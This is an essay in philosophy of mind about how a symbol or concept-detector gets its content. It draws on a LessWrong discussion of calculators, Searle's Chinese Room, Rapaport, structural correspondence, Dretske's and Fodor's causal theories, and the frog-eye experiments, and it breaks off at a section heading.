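# Meaning as a Symbol's Role in an Agent's Algorithm

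## Two calculators and a claim about concept-detectors

Theories of mental content try to explain how something inside a mind, a brain or a machine can be about something else. A memory of a street is about the street, and a digit in a ledger is about a number of coins. Philosophers disagree over where this aboutness comes from. Some say it comes from the rules a system uses to handle its inner symbols, others from the things in the world that cause those symbols to appear, and others from what the system does once a symbol has appeared. In February 2011, a short exchange on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, produced an unusual version of this last view, in which what an inner state is about depends on how the agent would have reason to improve that state.

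### States, contents and firing sets

After years of practice, a woman who gathers mushrooms to eat might have an inner state that switches on when she sees one edible kind and stays off for nearly everything else in the wood. When it switches on, she picks. This state is a concept-detector, meaning that it responds to some things and not to others, and the rest of the agent can act on its response. A neuroscientist could describe the state physically, as a certain number of cells firing at a certain rate. Someone else could describe its content by saying that it is about the edible mushroom. The content determines when the state is correct and when it is mistaken.

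The two descriptions no longer match when something goes wrong. *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, an essay from the same forum, describes a calculator struck by a cosmic ray. All its parts still work perfectly according to physics, yet its owner can rightly call it broken. "No collection of particles can be mistaken as to its own behavior," according to the essay, so anyone who speaks of a malfunction is measuring the device against a standard that physics does not supply and a theory of content must find.

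Suppose a poisonous lookalike grows in the same wood, and the gatherer's detector switches on for it too, and once, at dusk, for a wet leaf. The detector's firing set is everything that in fact switches it on, mistakes included, so it contains the lookalike and the leaf. Hardly anyone would say that the detector is therefore about edible mushrooms or lookalikes or leaves. If it were, it could never be wrong, because anything that switched it on would be one of the things it was about. Philosophers call it misrepresentation when a state occurs but its content does not hold. An account that leaves no room for misrepresentation has probably described something other than content.

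A related distinction, between syntax and semantics, applies to words, digits and other symbols. Syntax covers the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining and replacing them, while semantics covers what the symbols stand for and when a string of them is true. A computer program can replace one symbol with another by following a rule that doesn't mention what either stands for, so programs are good for studying how much of meaning the rules already contain.

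### Programs A and B

Wei Dai, the programmer behind the Crypto++ encryption library and an early proposal for digital money, came to that question from ethics. In *Another Argument Against Eliezer's Meta-Ethics* (2011), he criticised an account of what people mean by "right". Two days later, on 7 February according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he published *What does a calculator mean by "2"?* (2011), where he began by admitting that his previous argument was "at least partly wrong or confused". He wrote that he did not really understand what it is for a computation to mean something by a symbol, so he turned to the example of digits.

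Program A is an ordinary arithmetic calculator. It reads a string of characters as a formula in decimal notation and prints the result, so "9+12" gives "21". A commenter under the post divided the work into three routines, which parse the string into a tree, evaluate the tree and print the value as digits. Because of place value, a "2" with *n* digits after it in the same numeral contributes 2 × 10ⁿ, which is two in "12" and twenty in "21". Program B is a substitution cipher. It replaces each character with another from a fixed table, so "9+12" becomes "c6b3".

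Dai's intuition was that "2" means the number two in program A but means nothing in program B, which shuffles the digit blindly. This intuition needs a defence, because A also only manipulates symbols. His explanation was that A's handling of "2" corresponds to how the number two works, while B's handling of it corresponds to nothing except itself. Entering the sum the other way round, as "12+9", shows the difference. A prints "21" again, since the order of addition doesn't affect the total. B prints "b36c", and no fact about twelve and nine explains the change. On this view, A has a structural correspondence that B lacks, in that the relations among its symbols match the relations among the things they supposedly stand for.

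The explanation works only if numbers exist for A's symbols to correspond to. Dai noted that he was assuming some version of mathematical platonism, the view that numbers are abstract objects that exist regardless of what anyone writes or thinks. A formalist, who holds that mathematics is the manipulation of symbols by rules, would probably say that A is in the same position as B. Dai found that implausible but gave no argument against it. In a later thread, under the post *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, he called himself a "radical platonist".

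Some readers doubted that B's symbols are empty. One pointed out that B prints a "3" every time there is a "2" in its input, so an observer who sees the "3" can conclude that someone typed a "2". By that measure B does better than A, because the "2" in A's output "21" can come from the input "10+11", which has no "2". The same reader also allowed a more demanding sense of meaning, in which neither program means anything, because neither can work out the correct answer and then give a false one as a joke or to deceive.

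Dai's remarks in the *Naive Metaethics* thread contain an answer to the point about what B's output indicates. A hearer can infer from "it's raining outside" that there are puddles on the ground, and the speaker may even intend this, but the sentence does not mean that there are puddles. Similarly, B's "3" may support an inference about the input without being about the input. This blocks the objection, but it does not show that correspondence supplies meaning. Another reader of the calculator post, who also thought of meaning as a match between systems, noticed that a match runs both ways, so if the word "rock" matches rocks, then rocks match the word. This reader proposed to break the symmetry by asking which side causes the other, and added that a clever redescription might turn up a match for B too, which is a worry for any view that the rules for handling a symbol are enough to give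 it meaning.

Another comment proposed, without relying on matching, that the "2" in a calculator's output gets its meaning from the procedure that produces numerical results, and the "2" in the input gets its meaning from the procedure that uses numerical inputs. Someone replied with the example of a calculator left out in a hailstorm, where hailstones hit its buttons at random. The hailstorm surely means nothing by "2", but the calculator still adds the numbers. The example separates a symbol's producer, the process that creates it, from its user, the process that takes it as input and acts on it (much of the literature calls the user the consumer). An account of meaning has to specify how much a symbol's meaning depends on each.

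### The reply about concept-detectors

Dai briefly considered saying that by "2" program B means "the way B manipulates the symbol '2'", but dropped the idea because it didn't seem to help. One commenter responded to that sentence with a three-sentence comment about a detector inside an agent instead of the calculators.

The comment begins with the meaning of a concept-detector "in the more naive sense", meaning the concept it detects. The commenter says to consider this meaning in the context of an agent, and to take it to be how the detector ought to work, "as far as the agent can see". In brackets, the commenter adds that this is a matter of "knowable self-improvement". The commenter then connects the way the detector should be to how its properties control the agent's actions, and so to "the role the symbol plays in agent's algorithm". An agent's algorithm here is the whole procedure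 that turns its observations, beliefs and aims into actions, and a state's role is its causes and effects within that procedure, including its effects on action. In a final bracketed sentence, the commenter promises a simplification, because the detector is "blind to its purpose".

The commenter gave no example, argument or reply to objections. The following division into four claims is a reconstruction, and the commenter might have divided the view differently.

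1. A detector has content as part of an agent, and one has to look at the agent to find out what the content is.
2. The content is what the detector should respond to, which may differ from what it does respond to.
3. What the detector should respond to is a matter of what the agent could recognise as an improvement.
4. What counts as an improvement depends on how the detector steers the agent's actions.

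Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter recommended replacing questions about meaning with questions about the effect a speaker hopes to achieve. Dai asked in return whether a calculator, which hopes for nothing, would then mean nothing by "2". The same question applies to the reply about concept-detectors, because it appeals to an agent and neither A nor B has actions of its own to steer. The natural answer is that a calculator by itself does mean nothing by "2". Any difference in meaning between A and B would have to come from the people who use them, such as a shopkeeper who adds up the day's takings with A and a spy who has more use for B. Someone who shares Dai's intuition that A by itself means the number two will count this against the reply.

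The comment bases content on what the detector should do, which allows for mistakes. The gatherer's detector switches on for the poisonous lookalike but shouldn't, so the lookalike is part of the firing set but not part of the content. The "should" can be non-moral, as in "a bread knife should be sharp".

A refinement is a change to a detector that the agent would count as an improvement by its own standards. In the comment's account, a detector's content depends on which refinements the agent "can see." If that covers only what the gatherer could notice today, then a lookalike that she cannot yet tell apart from the good mushroom falls within the content, and eating it involves no error of detection. If it covers what she would notice after any amount of study, the detector may have been mistaken all along. The second reading is closer to what Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, had written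 about "right" under Dai's earlier post. Nesov wrote that an agent's best present verdict is not the standard, because the agent could improve itself and reach a better one.

Even the longer view may confuse a guide to content with content itself. In an example from *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, a machine has to find out what a man named Bob means by "water". It gives Bob all the time, intelligence and other resources he wants, and records what he decides. The post grants that a substance is water, in Bob's language, if and only if Bob would decide that it is under these conditions, but denies that this is the definition of "water". If Bob used the test himself, he would have to ask what he would decide, and to decide that he would have to ask again, without end. Dai made a similar point in the comments, that someone may have an excellent procedure for finding the trillionth digit of pi,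 but "the trillionth digit of pi" does not mean "whatever this procedure puts out". A defender of the comment can answer that the gatherer's standards concern mushrooms and stomachs, not her own future verdicts, so no regress starts. But then content seems to depend partly on the mushrooms and stomachs themselves.

The link to action is the most distinctive part of the comment. Suppose a second gatherer collects the same mushrooms to dye wool, and the poisonous lookalike gives the same colour. Her detector might fire at exactly the same things as the first gatherer's, but she has no reason to make it exclude the lookalike. If a detector's content depends on how its owner would refine it, the two detectors differ in content. The essay *What's a good ontology?* (2015) lends some support to the idea that aims decide where a concept's borders ought to lie. Its examples are colour words, such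 as Japanese *ao*, which covers both blue and green. People in a world of bright synthetic dyes may need more colour words than their ancestors did. The essay argues that how good a concept is can be checked as a matter of fact, but only relative to a goal. Goals also depend on the concepts an agent already has, so the agent has to choose concepts in rounds. The essay's argument is about which concepts are worth having, and the comment gives no argument for its further claim that the better concept is what the old detector was about all along.

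Arithmetic is a hard case for that step. *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* denies that a broken calculator is wrong because its answer would endanger the owner's finances, or because the owner hoped for a different number. A wrong total is still wrong if it happens to save somebody money. In the comment's defense, one can say that a person who relies on sums for many purposes has reason to want them correct whatever the purpose. But this usefulness only explains why the person wants correct sums, without explaining what makes them correct.

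The remark that the detector is blind to its purpose is the hardest part to understand. (The text has "context-detector" at this point, apparently a slip.) The commenter explained that the agent sees the detector's usability and its "direction of refinement" only in terms of "other instrumental heuristics", meaning other rules of thumb that serve the agent's ends. The cells behind the gatherer's detector contain no statement that its purpose is to help her eat safely. The detector is useful, and would be more useful if it excluded the lookalike, because of other things in her, such as her memory of an illness, her knowledge of gills and stems, and her wish to feed her family. The promised simplification is presumably that nobody has to search the detector for a hidden definition of its concept. How much this simplifies is open to doubt, because according to another comment in the same thread,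 the standard for any heuristic should come from the whole agent, and what a heuristic refers to is potentially no simpler than the whole of the agent's values. The approach would simplify the problem if only a few neighbouring rules bear on a given detector, but not by much if all of them do.

### Strong and weak readings

According to the comment, how a detector should be depends on its role in action, and this dependence can be total or partial. On a strong reading, use alone fixes content. Once we have described how the agent acts on a detector's response, and which refinements it therefore has reason to make, no further fact about causes, history or surroundings could change what the detector is about. On a weak reading, use is one factor among several.

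The strong and weak readings differ about two mushroom gatherers who live in distant woods. The gatherers cook what they pick in the same way, act the same way on what their detectors register, and would accept the same corrections. But their detectors are set off by different species, which look, taste and nourish the same. On the strong reading, both detectors have the same content, perhaps *good to eat*. The weak reading allows that each detector is about its local species, because that species shaped it.

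It is unclear from the text which reading the commenter had in mind. The text mentions no factor besides the role in action, which favours the strong reading. But the phrase "as far as the agent can see" allows for whatever the agent knows, and therefore for the observations that knowledge came from. The strong reading is easier to refute, because a single convincing pair of detectors with the same use but different content would be enough. Such a pair would not refute the weak reading, and almost nothing else would either, because few philosophers deny that use has some bearing on content. To make the weak reading worth defending, its proponents would have to explain what use contributes that causes and correspondences cannot.

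## Can rules for handling a symbol give it meaning?

Dai thought that "2" means the number two in calculator A because of how A handles the digit. On a syntactic account of meaning, the rules for handling a symbol either are its whole meaning or are enough to give it one. The rules must be formal in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, a formal theory in this sense refers only to the kinds and order of symbols and never to what they mean. Three different views give such rules a central role, and an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

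### Stich, Rapaport and Dai

The most radical position is the syntactic theory of mind, which the American philosopher Stephen Stich set out in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). The theory explains behaviour by the form of a person's inner states and by their causal links to stimuli, to movements and to one another. What the states are about plays no part. Stich's best-known example is Mrs T, an old woman with a failing memory, who still says that President McKinley was assassinated but cannot say whether he is dead. Ordinary speech gives no firm answer about whether she believes he was assassinated, and Stich concluded that a science of the mind should not depend on one.

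A theory of this kind might predict every movement of the mushroom gatherer's hand, but it has more trouble explaining why she so often picks an edible mushroom. That explanation has to mention the mushrooms and some relation between them and the state that made her reach. Stich's defenders can reply that the relation is causal and that the word "content" adds nothing to it. But most theories of content try to say which relation it is, so this reply leaves open the question those theories try to answer.

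William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Buffalo, retains the concept of meaning and holds that manipulating symbols is enough to produce meaning. Dai also retains the concept but requires the manipulation to match the structure of something else.

### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980) gives the best-known argument against a view like Rapaport's in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English that identifies the symbols by shape alone. People outside pass in bunches of symbols, and he follows the book to choose which symbols to pass back. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives are questions and the ones he returns are answers. The book is so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer would do if it ran the rule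 book as a program, and he still understands no Chinese.

Ten years later Searle set the argument out with numbered premises, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990).

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes meaning nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

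Stich rejects premise 2, at least for use in psychology. Rapaport rejects premise 3. Dai can accept every line, as long as "by itself" in premise 3 allows for a match between the syntax and something outside it.

Searle supports premise 3 in two ways that are in tension. He calls it a logical truth, true by definition at one level, and he also says that the room demonstrates it. If the premise is true by definition, the room only illustrates it, and an opponent will ask why definitions should settle what a mind can do. If the room is the evidence, the argument depends heavily on whether the man is the right place to look for understanding. According to the "systems reply", the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole room, including the baskets and the book, does. Searle answers that if he memorised the rules and the symbols and worked outdoors, he would contain the whole system and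 still not understand Chinese. An opponent can reply that one brain might support two sets of abilities, and that the English-speaking Searle might have no access to the other set.

In the same article, Searle makes another argument, one that does not depend on what he would notice about himself. He imagines getting bored with shuffling the symbols and deciding to treat them as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking through the window takes them as stock market predictions. He asks which of these meanings the system is "giving off", and claims that the number of possible interpretations is unlimited. This argument bears more directly on content than the question of felt understanding does, because it concerns what the symbols are about. But Searle only asserts that the other interpretations exist. Turning a long Chinese conversation into a sensible chess game would be hard, and perhaps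 nobody could do it.

### Rapaport's network

On the usual view, meaning needs two domains, symbols and things, and an interpretation that links them. Rapaport (2002), in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, replies to Searle by bringing the interpretation inside the system. When a person looks at a round plate, perception produces an inner state. That state and the person's symbol for "round" belong to the same system, so the link between them is internal and a syntactic theory can describe it.

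Rapaport also gives a regress argument. Someone who comes to understand one domain by comparing it with another must already understand the other domain. If that understanding always required a further comparison, nobody would understand anything. He concludes that a person must understand some domain simply by being used to handling its symbols, as a logician can be used to working in a system of proofs without assigning it any subject matter.

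Rapaport's model is Cassie, a computer program whose mind is a network of nodes and labelled links. On his theory, a node's meaning is its place in the whole network. If Cassie is told that something is round, it adds a node for the thing and links that node to the one for roundness. If it then learns that round things have curved surfaces, it adds a node for that rule, which gives the roundness node more connections and so a richer meaning. Stich had argued that a person with one isolated belief has no beliefs at all, whereas Rapaport would say that the person has a belief that means very little. He compares this person to a patient who carries a message from a doctor to a dentist but cannot link it to other things he knows, as the doctor and dentist can. A fax machine is in the patient's position, but one that linked its text to a store of knowledge might not be.

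Rapaport quotes a claim by the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum that the problem of meaning gets easier as a knowledge base grows. They wrote that if we renamed every term in a very large knowledge base G001, G002 and so on, we could still work out what each term's name must be. Carnap made a similar point in 1928 with a railway map. Even if the map has no names, a traveller may be able to identify a station by the pattern of lines that meet there.

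Lenat and Feigenbaum's reader, however, reconstructs the names using "our knowledge of the world". The reader already knows about the things and compares the pattern of G-numbers with them. This shows that a large network gives an outsider good evidence about its subject matter, but not that the network has a subject matter without the outsider. Rapaport concedes something close to this. Cassie cannot herself deal with the relation between her word "round" and an actual round thing, and only another agent can describe it. He accepts this because he is asking how someone understands a language, and he thinks external relations add nothing to the answer.

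If a state's content determines when the state is mistaken, then content depends on more than how inner states relate to one another. Suppose a wet leaf at dusk sets off a gatherer's mushroom detector. She expects gills, remembers similar mushrooms from last autumn and plans a soup, and all these states may be perfectly consistent with one another. The detector's response is an error because it doesn't match the leaf, and no relation among her inner states makes it one.

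### The pocket calculator

At a philosophy meeting in Chicago in 1991, Larry Hauser argued that a much simpler machine than Cassie, his pocket calculator Cal, thinks. His reasoning was that calculating is thinking and Cal calculates, so Cal thinks. He defended this by arguing that each standard people use to exclude Cal, such as consciousness or free will, either excludes people too or cannot be checked in anyone but oneself. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) gives the full exchange.

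One of these standards is that Cal's digits mean something to us but nothing to Cal. Hauser thought that Searle's version of this complaint was about consciousness. He preferred the philosopher Fred Dretske's version, in which Cal's signs lack causal connections to what they signify. Hauser replied that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote meaningfully about colours and sounds she could not perceive. He added that numbers are a poor case for Dretske's standard, since nobody perceives a number and numbers don't cause anything. Meaning two by "2" may require being able to count something, but a person cut off from all sensation could count breaths, and Hauser suggested that Cal can count key presses.

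Rapaport replied that Cal cannot count key presses, but he thought that its symbols have some meaning because Cal links the numerals on its buttons and display to data structures in its wiring. He took these structures to be the numbers, though he admitted that they are arguably only more numerals. He also wrote, "Perhaps Cal's symbols mean something different for it than for us". That possibility satisfied Rapaport but not Dai, who wanted "2" in a calculator to mean the same number that it means to us. Linking a printed digit to a pattern of voltages does not establish this, since one can still ask what the pattern is about.

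Rapaport concluded that Cal thinks in a minimal sense, because it has one mental ability, but not in the maximal sense in which people think. Cal has no theory of arithmetic, does not set its own problems and cannot interpret its own output. Hauser objected that this is a difference in amount, just as Lake Michigan contains more water than a glass does but contains it in the same sense.

Rapaport also asked how simple a thing could be and still think, and mentioned a cardboard "calculator" with a single sum on the front and its answer on the back. He was tempted to draw the line between devices that run a program and objects that only display a text. Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable *Artificial Addition* describes a device near this line. In an imagined world where nobody knows how addition works, engineers store sums in a giant table for numbers up to a hundred. The device prints an error message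 when asked for two hundred plus two hundred. Within its range, the table is as accurate as a real calculator, so correct answers in the cases tried so far do not show that a device adds. Saul Kripke's rival to addition, "quus", raises the same doubt about people.

### Two tests for correspondence

Dai's account needs a precise notion of matching. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a definition that he takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Take a set of symbols with a relation V among them, and a set of things with a relation H among them. A structural correspondence exists if some function f assigns a thing to each symbol, covering all the things, so that for any two symbols

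V(v₁, v₂) holds if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂)) holds.

On a railway map, V might be "a line joins these dots" and H "a track joins these towns". For calculator A, we need three-place relations. A prints the numeral *z* in response to "*x*+*y*" exactly when *z* names the sum of the numbers that *x* and *y* name, at least as long as the numbers fit on the display.

Dai said that the cipher, program B, corresponds to nothing except its own handling of symbols. But that handling follows a function, *s*. Dai's one example shows that *s* takes 9 to c, + to 6, 1 to b and 2 to 3. For a platonist such as Dai, *s* exists just as addition does, and B's treatment of "2" always matches it. B also preserves the way strings are joined. Encrypting "9+" and "12" separately and joining the results gives "c6b3", the same as encrypting "9+12" whole. Mathematicians call a function with this property a homomorphism,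 and philosophers use the same word for the correspondence between a map and its territory.

Dai might answer that *s* is only B's behaviour under another name, whereas addition is independent of A. That defence would not work against a cipher that replaces each digit with the next one, and 9 with 0. Its rule is adding one in arithmetic modulo ten, where 0 follows 9. Mathematicians knew that structure long before anyone programmed the cipher, so the cipher matches an independent part of mathematics, even though it shuffles digits as mechanically as B does. Either its "2" means two, or matching an independent structure is not enough for meaning.

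The other test concerns A itself. Suppose every numeral *n* in A names the number 2*n*. The output "9+12=21" then means 18 + 24 = 42, which is true. Every other sum is also true, because 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*).

Multiplication seems to expose the trick. A prints "12" for "3×4", and on the doubled reading this says that 6 × 8 = 24, which is false. But "×" is also a symbol, and we have no right to assume in advance what it means in A. Let it mean "multiply and then halve", and write this operation as *x* ∗ *y* = *xy*/2. Then 6 ∗ 8 = 24, as required, and in general

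2*a* ∗ 2*b* = (2*a* × 2*b*)/2 = 2*ab*,

which is the doubled reading of what A prints for "*a*×*b*". The numeral "1" keeps its special behaviour too. It now names two, and 2 ∗ *y* = *y*, so multiplying by it still changes nothing. The even numbers, with ordinary addition and halved multiplication, have exactly the structure that the whole numbers have with addition and multiplication. There is nothing special about doubling, either. For any one-to-one way *f* of renaming the numbers, we can define a new addition by the rule that *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) make *f*(*a* + *b*), and do the same for the other operations.

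Whether halved multiplication seems too contrived to be what A means by "×" depends on the starting point. Anyone who began with ∗ would define ordinary multiplication as "apply ∗ and then double". The American philosopher David Lewis argued that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that the more natural ones are better candidates for meanings. His proposal may be right, and it would support the reading on which A means ordinary multiplication, but it selects that reading by naturalness rather than by correspondence.

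### Newman's objection and Searle's wall

The mathematician Max Newman had raised the general problem in 1928 as an objection to Bertrand Russell. Russell had held that we learn only the structure of the physical world from science, meaning that some relation or other arranges its unperceived parts in a certain pattern. Newman replied that any collection of things has any pattern we like, provided it has enough members. For example, we can give a spoon, a Tuesday and the moon the same structure as the letters a, b and c in alphabetical order by defining a relation that holds from the spoon to the Tuesday, from the Tuesday to the moon, from the spoon to the moon, and in no other case. If every set of pairs counts as a relation, then knowing that some relation has a given structure means knowing little more than how many things there are. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

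The objection loses its force once somebody names the relation. Finding that tracks join towns in the same pattern as lines join dots is a real discovery, because "joined by a track" was not made up to fit the map. Carnap saw that his structural descriptions needed such a restriction, and he limited them to relations that correspond to something we can experience. Dai can likewise say that he named addition and did not invent a relation to suit A, so A's match with addition is an interesting fact about A. But A also matches halved multiplication on the even numbers, and Dai still has to explain why the match with the ordinary numbers is the one that gives "2" its meaning.

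Hilary Putnam and Searle extended the worry from structures to computations. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite program of a simple kind. Suppose a program has to pass through states P, Q, P and Q. A rock never returns to exactly the same physical condition, so over four moments it has four different conditions. If "P" stands for being in the first or third condition, and "Q" for being in the second or fourth, the rock has run the program. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle claimed that the wall behind his back implements the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program.

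The usual answer, which David Chalmers worked out in 1996, is that a program also specifies what would have happened with other inputs. If the shopkeeper had pressed "9+13", A would have printed "22". The wall has no keys, and nobody has shown that a different input would have made it display a different letter. Searle thought that a better definition of computation, with causal relations among the states, would probably rule the wall out. But he did not think this would solve the problem, because on his view a physical state counts as a symbol only when an observer treats it as one. If he is right, Stich has a problem too, since a syntactic theory of mind requires the syntax to exist before anyone describes it.

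The answer about other inputs seems to deal with walls and rocks, but it doesn't rule out the doubled reading. Under that reading, "9+13=22" means 18 + 26 = 44, which is also true. Whatever A would have printed in response to any input would be either true under both readings or false under both.

### Correspondences that a system uses

The main reply to these arguments adds a condition about use. According to Shea's *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), a matching structure can help to fix content only if the system relies on the match. In 2017, Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski gave this condition a causal form, requiring that the closeness of the match affect how well the system performs. If someone swaps two towns on a map, a traveller who relies on it gets lost. Someone could also pair the dots on the map with the planets, but no traveller's success depends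 on how well that pairing holds.

The condition excludes Newman's spoon and Searle's wall, because nobody gets anything done with those patterns. The causal test alone still doesn't settle whether the doubled reading is acceptable. If a fault makes A print "22" for "9+12", both the ordinary match and the doubled one fail, and the shopkeeper's accounts go wrong whichever match we cite.

We can separate the two readings only by looking at what people do before they press the keys and after they read the display. The shopkeeper presses "1" for each coin and, on seeing "21", expects to find twenty-one coins in the drawer. A glove seller might press "1" for each pair and, on seeing "21", set out forty-two gloves. The glove seller uses A's additions to keep track of twice the number on the display, though the two calculators can be exactly alike inside.

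A critic can still insist that "21" names forty-two even in the shop, and that a drawer "has forty-two" when it holds half that many coins. This critic agrees about which drawers fit the display and disagrees only about which abstract object the numeral names. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1965 that arithmetic does not settle which objects the numbers are, so there may be no fact about which object "21" names for its use to settle. This counts against Dai's platonist claim but does not affect the shopkeeper's use of the numeral.

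The same condition changes the conclusion about program B, the cipher. A spy's correspondent can decode "c6b3" because the table never maps two characters to the same one, and the correspondent relies on this. For the correspondent, the "3" stands for a "2" in the original message. Dai had counted this as inference, not meaning. But if relying on a match gives a symbol its content, the cipher's output has content whenever someone uses it to read a message.

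Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, also tie representation to use. They hold that computation is not enough for representation, and that a representing mechanism has the function of adjusting an agent's readiness to act. It must also be able to assess its information, for example by comparing two sources. They contrast it with a typewriter, which responds to every keystroke regardless of what the typist is writing. Calculator A resembles the typewriter in this respect. It does not act on its totals, and it cannot detect the error when its display shows "21" for a drawer of twenty coins.

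Whether the condition of use can save a structural account of meaning depends on the kind of symbol. Artiga describes a cricket with a cell that switches on at the ultrasound of a hunting bat. The cell and the sound correspond structurally in a trivial way, since the cell fires faster when the sound's frequency is higher. The cricket escapes because the cell is on at the right times, but it does not use the relation between "on" and "off" to learn how sounds are related. A person traveling from Paris to Berlin with a map does use relations, because they rely on the distances between dots to learn the distances between cities. Artiga therefore distinguishes a loose definition of structural representation, which includes the cricket's cell, from a stricter one that requires the system to use the relations among its symbols.

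Artiga doubts that either definition gives defenders of structural representation what they want. The loose one counts nearly every detector as a representation, and on the stricter ones the explanation may come from the added conditions about use rather than from structure. He is asking what makes something a representation, not what fixes its content, but the same difficulty arises for content. *Scientific representation*, a related paper about scientific models, argues that similarity of structure is often the means of representation but never what constitutes it.

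For the map, this goes too far if it suggests that structure plays no part. A traveller can plan a route that nobody has taken before, and the plan works because distances on the paper match distances on the ground. How the traveller handles the map explains why that match matters and the match with the planets doesn't, but it does not by itself explain why the traveller arrives. So Dai's account holds for maps in a weaker form, in which correspondence and use both contribute to content. This favours the weak reading of the reply about concept-detectors over the strong one, unless "use" already includes the success that the match produces.

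The mushroom gatherer's detector is much more like the cricket's cell than like a map. It is either on or off, and she does nothing with the relation between those two states. The pattern of two states would fit equally well whether "on" stood for "edible mushroom" or "edible mushroom or lookalike". Whatever makes the detector about one rather than the other has to come from what switches it on or from what she does when it fires.

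## What a detector detects: its causes or its uses

A symbol can mean different things depending on whether its producer or its user determines its meaning. Suppose hailstones hit a calculator's buttons, pressing "9", "+", "1" and "2", and program A displays "21". The input contains no numbers if its producer determines what it means, but it contains the number twelve if its user does, because A adds the "1" and "2" together as twelve.

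The person who brought up the hailstorm worried that whatever produces our moral judgements might be just as random. The reply was to ask whether someone surrounded by a confusing blur would mean nothing by "I see a red circle". Presumably she would mean something. But she learned the word "red" in better conditions, while the hail never learned anything, so a producer's past might matter even when it performs poorly now.

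### When every cause counts

On the simplest producer-side account, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls this the crude causal theory. The theory equates a detector's content with its firing set, so the gatherer's detector could never be wrong about a leaf.

Fred Dretske, the philosopher whose standard Hauser tried out on his pocket calculator, gave the idea a more careful form in 1981. On his definition, a state of type R indicates a condition of type C if and only if, given certain background conditions,

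P(C | R) = 1.

In words, whenever R occurs, C is certain to hold. C need not cause R, because the two may share a cause, but the link must be more than a coincidence. A ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. If people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them, the ringing would no longer indicate that somebody is at the door.

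A state that indicates C never occurs without C, so indication alone doesn't allow for error. In a wood where the poisonous lookalike grows, the gatherer's detector indicates at most that an edible mushroom, or a lookalike, or a certain sort of leaf is in front of her. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the content. He pointed out that it also arises when nobody makes a mistake. In the encyclopedia's example, Mick's talk about his childhood dog reminds Scott of his own childhood cat, so talk about a dog causes a thought about a cat.

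One repair is to count only the causes that operate in favourable conditions. This rules out the leaf, which fooled the gatherer at dusk but would not have at noon, but it doesn't rule out the lookalike, which fools her at noon too. We could also require that only edible mushrooms can set off the detector in favourable conditions, but that assumes the content we were trying to find.

Between 1987 and 1990, Fodor developed his own remedy, which was to compare the causal links. On a dark night, a cow may make someone think "horse". Fodor proposed that this link depends on the link from horses to that thought, but not vice versa. If horses stopped causing the thought, cows in the dark would stop causing it too, but if the person learned to recognise cows in the dark, horses would still cause it. He called this asymmetric dependence. On his theory, a symbol means X if Xs cause it as a matter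 of law and every other cause depends asymmetrically on that law.

The remedy works for the wet leaf. If the gatherer carried a lamp, the leaf would lose its effect while the mushrooms kept theirs. It works less well for the lookalike, because she cannot tell the two species apart, and a change in her eyesight that broke one causal link would break the other. She could learn to distinguish them by their gills, but she could then reject either species and keep responding to the other. We assume she would reject the lookalike because we know she is after the edible kind. Fodor can't rely on that knowledge, because he wanted the dependence between causal links to explain content without assuming any content.

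The main difficulty with asymmetric dependence is that it may hold because the symbol already has its meaning, and may not hold when nothing else fixes that meaning. The encyclopedia entry adds that Fodor's laws concern an "intact" perceiver, presumably someone whose perception works as it should. If so, the theory needs an account of what perception is for, and most alternatives to Fodor's theory start with such an account.

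### What the frog's fibres respond to

Philosophers have argued about these alternatives mostly using the example of frogs. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), by Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, describes how single fibres in a frog's optic nerve respond when objects move in front of its eye. Different kinds of fibre respond to different features of the scene, such as a lasting edge or a general dimming. One kind responds best to a small dark object that enters the fibre's part of the visual field, stops, and then moves intermittently.

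The team also showed the frog a colour photograph of its natural surroundings. When they moved the whole photograph, these fibres did not respond. When they moved a fly-sized object across the picture, the fibres fired strongly, but when they fixed the object to the picture and moved both together, the fibres did not respond. They suggested that this behaviour closely fits a system for detecting a bug within reach. Yet a frog will starve among motionless flies, and it will snap at almost any small thing that moves, including a lead pellet.

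The German zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert studied the common toad in more detail from the 1960s on. He put a toad in a glass vessel, moved strips of black card around it, and counted how often the toad turned towards them. A strip that moved lengthwise, as a worm crawls, made the toad turn and snap. The same strip at the same speed had little or no effect when it moved crosswise, standing on end. Large squares made the toad duck or turn away. Ewert found cells in the optic tectum, the main visual centre of a toad's brain, whose firing depended on shape and movement in much the same way. After damage to a region in front of the tectum, toads also snapped at crosswise strips, large shapes and the experimenter's hand.

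These experiments describe a firing set with unusual precision, but they don't settle whether a toad that snaps at cardboard is making a mistake. The cells fired as their wiring would lead us to expect. To call the snap an error, we need a reason to say that the cells' state is about worms, or food, and the recordings don't provide one.

### How a state earns control of movement

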